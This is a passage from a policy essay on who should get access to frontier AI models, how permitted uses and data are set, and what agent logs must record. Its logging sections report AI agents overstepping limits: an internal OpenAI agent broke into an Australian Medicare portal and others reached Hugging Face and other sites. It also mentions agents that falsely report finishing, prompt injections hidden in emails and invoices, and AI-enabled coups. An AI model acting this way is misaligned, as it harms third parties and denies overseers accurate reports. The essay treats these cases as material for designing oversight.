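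This favours giving access to a few organisations first and widening it later. The first few dozen partners fix the software that everyone uses, so they do the most good per organisation, and the provider can vet each one by hand. Later applicants mostly protect themselves, and the provider has to check them faster. Widening is still right once the shared software has improved or an open-weight model of similar capability is close, because that is when small organisations need the model most. Anthropic widened access in October, about six months after Glasswing began, and given AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag, it could hardly have waited much longer.

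Toh and Jain consider it a mistake to give everyone each new capability without conditions, and also a mistake to lock down low-risk systems because of worry about the most powerful ones. They would keep open weights for models in education and much research, where people benefit from running a model privately or adapting it to a neglected language.

### June 2026: the US government steps in

Until June 2026, the developers mostly weighed these premises by themselves. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on vetting the most advanced models for national-security risks. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

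The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins stressed in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that participation is voluntary and that the order creates no licensing regime. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warned that officials might widen or narrow the scope of the review without public notice or consultation.

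Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The directive didn't require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to check every customer's nationality.

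Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5 that the company had released widely that week. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

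Nationality is a crude test of who will misuse a model. It excluded a British hospital's security team and would have admitted an American extortionist. The test makes more sense if the concern was espionage, since export controls target foreign states, but a foreign intelligence service can presumably find an American to open an account.

On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, O'Brien reported. It also said that Sol didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. Hours later Anthropic announced that the government had let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the weaker and supposedly safer model, stayed offline. A possible reason for this apparently absurd result is that a way round the safeguards matters most in a model that anyone can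 sign up for, and Mythos 5 was going only to selected users.

Earlier that week Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, had said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found that other public models, some of them Chinese, posed the same risks, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. If he is right, people who wanted to misuse Fable could have used an equivalent model instead, and the restriction achieved little. He may not have seen everything the government had, but it published no evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether he or the officials were mistaken.

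Companies then began to compete for a place among the "trusted partners" who get the newest models before the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as among the most sought-after in corporate America and reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme. A company that doesn't know the criteria can't work to meet them or show that officials misapplied them. By contrast, applicants to Anthropic's programme can at least read which certificates the company wants.

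### Developer, government or independent body

A developer knows its model best and can change a safeguard within hours. But it earns money from the customers it admits, and it may gain from making its product sound dangerous. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and more or less announced a cyber weapon, though he granted there was some truth in it. Toh and Jain object to developers acting as gatekeepers because nobody independent verifies the developers' decisions.

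Toh and Jain call regulation by statute authoritative but slow and coarse. The June directive, by contrast, took effect within hours, but its basis was obscure. The government has advantages that no developer has, including secret intelligence and the power to bind all companies at once, but it also has its own interests. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national-security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic was suing. Nothing published shows that this dispute influenced the directive, but the administration can't easily dispel the suspicion without giving written reasons.

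Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies which tier a model belongs in. Such a body could work quickly, since AISI and CAISI apparently produced their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in under two weeks, between its launch on 16 July and the planned release of its weights by 27 July. Giving the body power to enforce its decisions would be harder. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. Keeping the body independent would also be difficult. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the directive. The May draft of the executive order routed consultation directly to the head of the department's standards institute, but the signed version routes it through the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee.

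Outside evaluators, providers and governments should probably divide the work. An outside evaluator can measure whether a capability is new and whether misusers can get it elsewhere, and it has no customers to please. The provider has to verify applicants, because it runs the accounts. A government acting under a statute should decide whether to block a release, because weighing one group's safety against another's loss is a political judgement. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The statute should also give refused applicants a way to appeal and give each restriction an end date that takes into account how long open-weight models take to catch up. Officials may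 have to keep the test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but they could still publish the threshold and the result.

### Who restricts the gatekeeper

The discussion so far concerns outsiders, but the developer's own staff get the model first, often months earlier, and sometimes without the usual safeguards. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. In 2025 they found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent for the most advanced systems. They proposed a board to supervise decisions about internal use and a team to enforce the rules day to day. They also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and concluded that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than a public release. Courts could therefore perhaps apply some of these texts to internal use, depending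 on how they read them.

The vetting period in the June order applies before a release, so it seems not to cover a model that a developer uses only internally. The directive to Anthropic did restrict the developer's own staff, but by nationality, so an American executive was unaffected. Internal use has already caused harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's own agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July, by which time the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

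Restricting access is harder for executives than for staff, because executives can change the rules that bind everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that exclusive access to very advanced AI could let a few people seize control of a state. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the help of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI that outperforms the best human experts in strategy, weapons design and hacking could replace many of these helpers. If everybody had such AI, rival groups could still check one another. But Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and access within each company to narrow as AI takes over the researchers' work. A chief executive might then demand unmonitored access, citing productivity, and a head of state might do the same, citing national security.

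This counts against restricting access, because every safeguard that keeps a capability from the public also widens the gap between the public and whoever is exempt. The gap could matter even if it lasts only months. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that, once AI fully automates AI research, there is a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates within four months. In that scenario, a four-month head start, which today helps defenders patch their software, would be like having ChatGPT while everyone else had GPT-2.

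Davidson and colleagues say they mean AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote. An early monopoly also looks less likely in 2026, because at least two companies have models roughly as strong as Mythos Preview and open-weight developers follow within months. That short lag weakens the case for restricting access, but it is reassuring here. The forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* applies the argument to Glasswing, arguing that Mythos reduces the number of people needed for a coordinated attack on infrastructure and that Anthropic gave it to firms that already control much of that infrastructure. This seems to me the wrong worry, because dozens of firms, many of them competitors, are more likely to expose a plot than to join one. Access by a few people at the top of Anthropic or OpenAI, which no customer programme limits, would be closer to what Davidson and colleagues fear.

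*AI-enabled coups* recommends restricting some access rather than releasing everything. Dangerous cyber capabilities should go first to the people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring how they use them. Inside the company, a model without safeguards should be available only through a system that logs its use, or only with approval from more than one person, and these controls should apply to senior executives too. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version raised the possibility that leaders would use such precautions as a pretext for putting their own allies in charge of the laboratories. Davidson and colleagues' proposals would partly address this by giving oversight to several bodies, including legislators from all the major parties. The customer approvals of June 2026 fell well short of this, since the administration alone decided who was on the list.

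## Permitted purposes and permitted data

Purpose is harder to govern than identity because users can prove who they are but not what they intend, and an honest user and a dishonest one may send the same request. Purposes also change after a provider has checked them. For example, an honest security tester who finds a valuable flaw may later decide to sell it.

A workable rule therefore has to refer to something observable. Providers and governments use five substitutes for purpose: a list of forbidden uses, proof of authorisation for the target system, a declared use case, a contract clause, and disclosure of the legal basis.

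### What each substitute observes

Acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden uses, often rely on the user's intent. OpenAI requires Daybreak members to accept a policy against cyber abuse, which includes dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Nobody can observe malicious intent directly, but authorisation is usually written down, and a reviewer can find an excess by comparing that document with a record of what the user did. The parts about authorisation probably give the policy most of its practical force, though the ban on malicious intent still gives OpenAI grounds to remove someone whose intent becomes clear later.

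A declared use case is easy to fake, so it is mainly useful later, when the provider can compare it with what the customer does.

A contract clause binds the customer's whole organisation, including staff the provider never meets. It works if the customer fears a lawsuit or losing the contract, and if the provider can find out about a breach.

Disclosure of the legal basis means the customer shows the warrant, statute or legal opinion it relies on. This suits governments, which need legal authority for much of what they do to people. It tests whether a use is lawful but does not settle whether the provider should help with it.

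### A security test of someone else's system

A chain of clinics might hire a tester to attack its online booking site, which the tester doesn't own. A criminal could describe the job in the same words, so an AI provider needs proof of authorisation to tell the two apart. A list of forbidden uses or a declared use case wouldn't distinguish them. OpenAI therefore allows Daybreak members to test systems they don't own only with explicit permission.

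The permission has to be precise. The booking site passes card details to a payment company's server, and the clinics can't authorise an attack on that server because it isn't theirs. If the tester's agent follows the connection and starts probing, it leaves the authorised scope even though nobody's purpose has changed. The scope should therefore list systems by address and specify which data and actions are allowed. For example, it could let the agent open one dummy record to show that a flaw exposes patient files, but not copy the database.

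A scope written this way is much easier to enforce than a ban on malicious hacking, because a network filter can block every address that isn't on the list. An impostor could still forge the owner's permission, so a provider can ask the owner to publish a code on the site, which only someone who controls the site can do. That would stop most impostors, but not one who has already broken into the site.

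### A lawful search through everyone's records

Suppose a police force buys six months of a city's phone-location records from a data broker and asks a model to score each of the city's one million residents for likely involvement in drug dealing. Suppose also that its lawyers correctly conclude that it needs no warrant because it bought the records.

Requiring proof of authorisation doesn't help here, because the police own both the computers and the data. The declared use case is accurate. A contract that permits all lawful uses permits this one too, because it is lawful according to the legal opinion.

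The search could still do a lot of harm. If 1,000 of a million residents are drug dealers, and the model flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else, it flags 900 dealers and 9,990 other people. About 92% of those flagged are not dealers, and officers may start watching all of them. Before such models existed, the police could have bought the same records but would have lacked the staff to read them.

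Of the five substitutes, only a list of forbidden uses or a clause naming specific uses could stop this search, and either would have to be well worded. The police could deny that a ban on "mass surveillance" covers their project. They would find it harder to dispute that they had broken a ban on scoring named people who aren't already under investigation, because anyone who sees the output can tell whether it contains such scores.

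### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in 2026 over how to word Claude's permitted uses. During talks in autumn 2025 about using Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

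Anthropic restricted autonomous killing because it thought Claude couldn't do it reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. For the surveillance restriction, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was describing how its models behave and wasn't second-guessing military operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

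The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts set the limits on the military, and a supplier shouldn't add its own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had proposed in one meeting that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also feared loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

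Anthropic's argument about weapons is strong now but will weaken as models become more reliable. Its argument about surveillance doesn't have this limit, and the police example suggests that Anthropic is right about the law. But the argument doesn't explain why a company should fill the gap in the law, and the Pentagon's objection has some merit here. A restriction agreed in advance isn't a veto, since the customer can refuse to sign. A vague restriction can become one, though, because an officer who doesn't know whether a search counts as "mass surveillance" has to ask somebody, probably Anthropic, which wrote the term.

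In practice Anthropic had very little control. The California court found that the usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce the policy technically, see the Pentagon's prompts, or switch the model off. If an agency had used Claude to run the police force's search, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The California court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that the company didn't meet the first statute's definition of a risk. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. The first statute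 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the second covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also found that a refused contract term, not Anthropic's public advocacy, had prompted the exclusion.

Neither court held that the Pentagon must accept a supplier's restrictions, and the California court said explicitly that the department may choose its vendors. The courts disagreed about how far it may go beyond choosing another vendor, for instance by making its contractors drop Anthropic too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use the second statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the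 government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has alternatives to Claude. A forum post, *When the court said Orwellian*, claims that OpenAI signed an "any lawful use" term and that xAI agreed without conditions. If so, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the two forbidden uses but didn't prevent the Pentagon from using other models for them.

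### What "lawful" currently includes

The effect of an "all lawful uses" term depends on what the law forbids, and the executive branch writes some of the relevant rules itself. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2024), issued under President Biden, bans agencies from using AI to track people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights. It also forbids them to let AI make final decisions on immigration status or to remove the human from decisions about nuclear weapons.

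The ban wouldn't apply to the police force in the example, even if it were a national-security agency, because a force that scores residents on their movements isn't relying "solely" on their speech or religion. Under the framework, classifying someone as a national-security threat is still presumed to be "high-impact" if the result could affect their liberty or job. High-impact uses require a risk assessment, realistic testing, trained operators and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements for up to a year at a time, and departments must publish the number of waivers annually.

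It is unclear whether the 2024 framework still binds agencies. For government AI outside national-security systems, it deferred to M-24-10, a memorandum from the White House budget office. That office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025. The newer memorandum also requires testing and human oversight for high-impact uses. In January 2026, Hegseth issued a Pentagon memorandum under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It requires an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services.

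A committee of the National Security Council can amend the 2024 framework, so a use that was unlawful when a provider signed a contract could become lawful without a vote in Congress. This strengthens the argument for naming forbidden uses in the contract, because a clause that names a use stays the same until both parties change it.

### The August 2026 framework

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* is a more ambitious proposal, a draft policy for an AI company that sells to governments. A former Google DeepMind researcher published it on the Alignment Forum in August 2026. The researcher had shown an earlier version to senior Google employees, and offers this one as a starting point for other companies.

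Its first standard forbids using the company's AI in any system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack. An identifiable decision-maker must form an independent judgement, so a system that produces recommendations too quickly for that person to do so fails the standard. Defences against incoming missiles are exempt.

The second standard forbids untargeted profiling. The company's AI may not turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of individuals unless investigators already have specific facts about each person. Those facts can't come from the model's own output, and bulk data includes data that was bought. For people in the United States, and for U.S. citizens and permanent residents anywhere, a judge must also approve the analysis. The police search seems to fail all of these requirements. The rule avoids the problem of purpose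 because it applies to what goes into the model and what comes out.

The framework also tries to fix Anthropic's inability to detect or stop a breach. Any use that might fall under either standard must run in the company's own cloud, or on the customer's machines with a permanent connection to the company. The company monitors use and can suspend service within 72 hours of reasonable suspicion. It provides disconnected systems only with narrow models for tasks such as translation, and removes the models' other capabilities as far as it can. Licences for these models expire after 12 months.

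A review body of seven employees examines sensitive contracts before the company signs them. At least four members come from AI research and two from teams that work with government customers. If a contract requires "all lawful use", cleared members can read the government's legal opinions. The body can't block a contract, but if it objects, the chief scientist or chief executive must explain in writing any decision to go ahead. Each year, the company's AI staff receive a report on how many times this happened.

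Counting overrides is clever because it leaves the decision with the executives but makes it harder for them to ignore the body habitually. The government's published waiver totals work similarly. Still, staff can't tell from a count of two whether the executives overrode an objection to a town's camera contract or to a targeting system, and the written explanations stay confidential. Another provision may have more effect. Employees can ask whether their project went ahead over an objection, and if it did, the company can't require them to stay on it. Losing them would matter to a company that needs scarce researchers.

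The body's independence is less secure than its elaborate procedures suggest, because the chief scientist appoints every member and can remove any of them with a written explanation. A chief scientist who wanted few objections could appoint people who rarely object. Under the standards, the company's AI "will not be used" in certain ways, but either of two executives can authorise those uses. These prohibitions are strong presumptions with a record of exceptions, and a customer or employee would be wrong to treat them as absolute limits.

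The profiling standard also has a large gap. It exempts "overt, publicly acknowledged government data analysis for non-intelligence purposes". The police could claim this exemption if they publicly announced their scoring programme and called it crime prevention. Reviewers would then have to decide what the programme was for, which the standard otherwise doesn't require them to do.

The framework also makes two optimistic legal assumptions. It assumes that a company lawyer's presence makes the body's deliberations confidential, and that the company can later show a court selected parts to prove its diligence. American courts generally ask whether the main purpose of a communication was legal advice, and they tend not to let a party disclose the helpful documents and withhold the rest on the same subject.

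The D.C. Circuit's ruling, issued a month after the framework, creates a more serious difficulty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its military model after delivery. The court still found a risk, partly because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A company that followed the August framework would keep a real ability to suspend a military customer, which would give the government a stronger argument than it had against Anthropic. The framework reduces this problem by allowing partial restrictions when suspension would endanger personnel. But any provider able to stop misuse could also stop legitimate use, so no wording of the framework will remove the conflict completely.

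A final objection is that a company committee shouldn't set limits for an elected government. The framework states that its limits will lapse once Congress legislates, but this happens only if the chief scientist and five of the seven members agree that the new law is at least as strict. If Congress deliberately chose a weaker rule, the company would keep its own. As a seller it is entitled to do so, but it would not be deferring to Congress.

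### What users may put in

Rules on purposes often fail without rules on data, because many harmful uses require particular records. A framework has to specify which data users may enter, which data an agent may access through connected systems, and which data the system may output.

Purpose limitation is the main principle for inputs. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Suppose a hospital collects patient records for treatment, and a manager pastes some into an approved model to write fundraising letters. The manager may be entitled to see the records and use the model, but the hospital didn't collect the records for fundraising. To catch this, the hospital has to attach the permitted purpose to the records when it collects them.

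The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) restricts controlled-access genomic data to the uses that research participants consented to. Some consented to any health research, and others only to the study of one disease. The institution that deposits the data records these limits. Researchers who want the data must describe a specific project, which an NIH committee checks against the limits. Approved researchers may not try to identify participants or share the data with outsiders, including by pasting it into a public chatbot.

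A committee can check the purpose of a project here because the project and the limits on data use are both written down in advance. This review would be far too slow for every request to a general-purpose model, but it is feasible for a few sensitive data sets. It has the same weakness as Anthropic's contract. Once researchers have downloaded the data, the committee can't see what they do with it and relies on their university to supervise them.

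### What an agent may reach

An agent can collect data that no user entered, so restricting what users enter isn't enough. Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, every program and user should have only the permissions that the job requires.

Agents often break this rule because they log in as the person they work for. Suppose a personnel manager asks an agent to book her travel. It needs her calendar and a booking site, but her login also gives it access to salary and sickness files. The agent might open them by mistake, or because someone has hidden an instruction in a hotel's email. Her employer could give the agent its own account, which can read only her calendar for one week. The agent then couldn't open the files even if it tried to follow the hidden instruction.

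Narrow permissions are inconvenient. Staff can't foresee every step of a task, which is why they value agents, but an agent with narrow permissions will keep stopping to ask for more. An administrator who tires of these requests may grant every permission. It is probably better to start with a narrow set for each kind of task and widen it when the records show a repeated need.

Permissions can also cause harm in combination. An agent with access to the calendar and the door records might work out that an employee leaves early every Tuesday for medical treatment. Whoever approves the second permission should therefore consider what it would reveal when combined with the first.

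### What may come out

Outputs need separate checks because permitted data can produce a forbidden disclosure. Suppose a company lets an agent report average salaries but not individual ones. A user learns that the ten people in a department earn £50,000 on average, and that the nine who aren't the director average £45,000. The director's salary is then 10 × £50,000 minus 9 × £45,000, or £95,000. Each answer was acceptable alone, so the check has to take earlier answers into account. This matters more when agents ask the questions, because they can ask thousands in an afternoon.

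Statistical offices control access to confidential research data through the Five Safes, a set of questions that staff at Britain's Office for National Statistics developed. The questions are whether the project is an appropriate use, whether the researchers are trustworthy, whether the setting prevents unauthorised copying, whether the data could still identify someone, and whether the results are safe to publish. An office can offset weakness in one area with strength in another. For example, it might let researchers use very detailed records in a locked room where staff inspect every table before it leaves, but release only heavily simplified records for download.

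A trained model can itself be an unsafe output. In 2025 the NIH told researchers not to share generative models trained on its controlled-access genomic data, and not to keep them after the project ends, because a model may reproduce parts of its training data. It makes sense to forbid the release because nobody can inspect a model's weights the way an inspector can check in a few minutes whether a table identifies anyone.

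The Five Safes assume that research results needn't name anybody. Police forces, hospitals and banks can't assume this, because they often need answers about particular people. Their rule on outputs must specify which people the system may report on and what facts must exist beforehand, much as the August framework does for suspects.

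## What a log must record to serve as evidence

Nobody can enforce a rule on permitted data or authorised scope without finding out what the user or agent did. A log is a time-ordered record of those actions that an organisation keeps to reconstruct events later. Monitoring means reading activity, often from the same records, while there is still time to act on it. A company with a good log and poor monitoring can still find out what went wrong, but perhaps only months later. An audit judges evidence against stated criteria, so an auditor who relies on an incomplete log may miss whatever it omits.

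### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was in roughly this position in 2026. On 18 June, US time, one of its internal agents, running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the case through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

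OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The government's systems had failed to detect the break-in too, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

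OpenAI could find the break-in in August because it had logged the agent's run. It told the Australians that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The absence of patient files from the log is good evidence that the agent opened none, provided the log recorded every file the agent opened. If some reads went unrecorded, the agent could have opened a patient file and OpenAI's statement could still be true.

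The Australian accounts also differ on a detail that a log could settle. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contact with the Institute of Health and Welfare as "entirely normal", with access only to public information. In the later timeline, the agent tried to get non-public data there. The accounts could both be right if those requests were refused, but an investigator would want to see refused requests as well as successful ones.

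### What an investigator asks

It is better to choose a log's fields by asking what an investigator will need to know than to keep everything and work out later what matters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 50 petabytes of records (50 million gigabytes) to search, and that the review cost more than $500,000 a day even with AI doing much of the sifting. On 29 September, the company discovered that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government site in June, including non-public data on bushfires. OpenAI was looking for cases in which models changed websites or used passwords and other credentials. Separate log fields for website changes and credential use might have reduced much of the search to a simple query.

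An agent's instructions may come from a person, another agent, or a sentence hidden in a document that the agent read. The log should therefore include the exact instruction, the account it came from, and the source of any other text the model received.

A log must record the model version, the user's access tier and the safeguards that were active at the time of each request. A provider may change a model without changing its name, and a user's access tier can change from one day to the next. Without this record, an investigator can't tell whether a filter failed or somebody had switched it off. The log must also include the model's actual output, because models usually generate text partly at random and running the same request again may produce a different answer.

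A log should record the name and version of each file the agent read, since someone may have edited the file afterward.

The log needs to record each tool the agent called, with the full command and the tool's reply. An entry that says only "used the database" could describe looking up one patient or copying every patient's record.

The log should record who approved the action and what the approver saw. An employee who clicked "approve" on a screen that showed a payee but no amount did not meaningfully approve the amount.

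A log must record what the agent changed. An agent may report that it has finished when it hasn't, so the best evidence is a confirmation from the system it acted on, with the values before and after the change. These values also help people undo the damage. OpenAI's review found cases of "agent spam", in which models posted material on other organisations' websites that then needed cleaning up, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. A list of the changes would make such cleanup much quicker.

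The software that carries out the agent's tool calls should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to alter it. Otherwise an investigator has only the agent's own account, which the agent may have got wrong or rewritten.

### A record of one payment

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks an agent to settle a claim for a damaged car. This claims agent checks the garage's invoice and instructs a second agent, which handles payments, to pay £1,840. The log entry for the payment might look like this:

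| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number and time | 48,213; 3 December 2026, 14:07:22 UTC |
| Acting agent | Payments agent, instance 7c1 |
| Chain of delegation | Claims handler, staff number 118 → claims agent, instance 2f9 → payments agent, instance 7c1 |
| Triggering record | 48,209 (the claims agent's instruction) |
| Instruction | "Pay invoice 903 on claim 5521" |
| Permission | One payment of up to £1,840 to garage 77, valid until 15:00 |
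| Model and safeguards | Exact model version; access tier; version of the filter settings |
| Data read | Invoice 903, version 2; bank details of garage 77, version 5 |
| Tool call | Create payment: garage 77, £1,840.00 |
| Approval | Staff number 118, 14:06:50; screen showed payee, amount and invoice |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment, reference 66120; claim changed from "open" to "paid" |
| Previous hash | 41be…c07a |
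| Hash of this record | 9f2c…d318 |

If the record named only the claims agent as the source of the instruction, an investigator couldn't tell which handler had started the task, because dozens of handlers may use the same agent in an hour. With the triggering record, she can trace the payment back to the claims agent's instruction and then to the handler's request.

She can also compare the permissions along the chain. The handler might be allowed to spend £5,000 on a claim and let the claims agent spend £2,000, and the claims agent might then let the payments agent spend only the £1,840 needed for this payment. No step should increase the permission. If the payments agent had permission to spend £10,000, somebody gave it more than they had, and she could use the chain to find the step where that happened.

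If the money went to a fraudster, the data fields could help her find the cause. The garage's bank details might have changed between versions 4 and 5, or the invoice might have contained a hidden instruction to pay a different account. She couldn't tell either of these from a mistake by the model if the log recorded only the payment.

### Identifying agents to outsiders

An organisation can number its AI agents however it likes, but the owner of an outside server that an agent contacts can't interpret those numbers. A server log typically holds little more than a network address and the request, so the owner may not know that the visitor was an AI agent or whom to contact about it.

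*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers, alongside activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier works a bit like a number plate. A website doesn't have to learn who sent the agent, as long as the provider can look up the identifier when something goes wrong. A digital signature from the provider makes the identifier hard to forge.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to delegation. An agent presents credentials that identify the user and the agent, and a delegation token that sets out what the user has authorised the agent to do. The design builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind most "sign in with" buttons. If the garage's bank received such credentials with the payment, it could reject an instruction above the limit, and its log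 would contain the same chain of delegation as the insurer's.

A misbehaving agent might leave out its identifier, so the provider should attach it at a network gateway that all the agent's traffic has to pass through. An agent that bypasses the gateway will still be anonymous. In the Medicare case, an identifier might have let the Australians contact OpenAI in June, but only if they had noticed the break-in. Identifiers are therefore more useful for tracing an incident than for detecting it.

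### Making edits detectable

An investigator also has to know that nobody has changed the log since the event. A common method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, changing even one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

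To build a hash chain, the software calculates a hash for each record from the record itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of text end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀. Suppose it has five records and someone changes the amount in record 3 from £1,840 to £840. Record 3 now gives a different h₃. h₄ is calculated from h₃, so it changes too, and so does h₅. An investigator who recalculates the chain from the start will find that the stored hashes don't match the recalculated ones from record 3 onwards.

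This catches a clerk who can edit records but not the hashes, but it doesn't catch whoever keeps the whole log. That person can change record 3, recalculate h₃, h₄ and h₅, and store the new values. The chain will then be consistent even though it contains a false record. An ordinary computer can do the recalculation in seconds, even for a million short records.

Giving the latest hash to an outsider makes such changes detectable. If the insurer sends h₅ to a regulator at midnight and someone rewrites record 3 the next morning, the new chain's final hash won't match the regulator's copy. The regulator needs to store only 64 characters a night and doesn't have to see any claims. In 1995, the timestamping company Surety began publishing its hashes in the *New York Times*, so hiding a later change would have required altering the copies held in libraries.

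Depositing hashes doesn't protect records made since the last deposit. If a company deposits a hash every midnight, an employee who makes a fraudulent payment at noon has twelve hours to rewrite the entry, so a company with fast-moving agents should deposit a hash every few minutes. A company could also keep two versions of its log and give the hash of one to its regulator and the hash of the other to its auditor. The regulator and auditor would have to compare hashes to notice. Depositing hashes also can't establish that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event.

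The insurer could keep confidential text out of the chain by storing the handler's instruction separately and putting only its hash in the record. It could then delete the instruction when the law requires it, and the rest of the chain would still pass verification. Short texts, such as a date of birth, need a random value added before hashing. Otherwise, an outsider could hash every possible date until one matched.

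### Proving one record among a million

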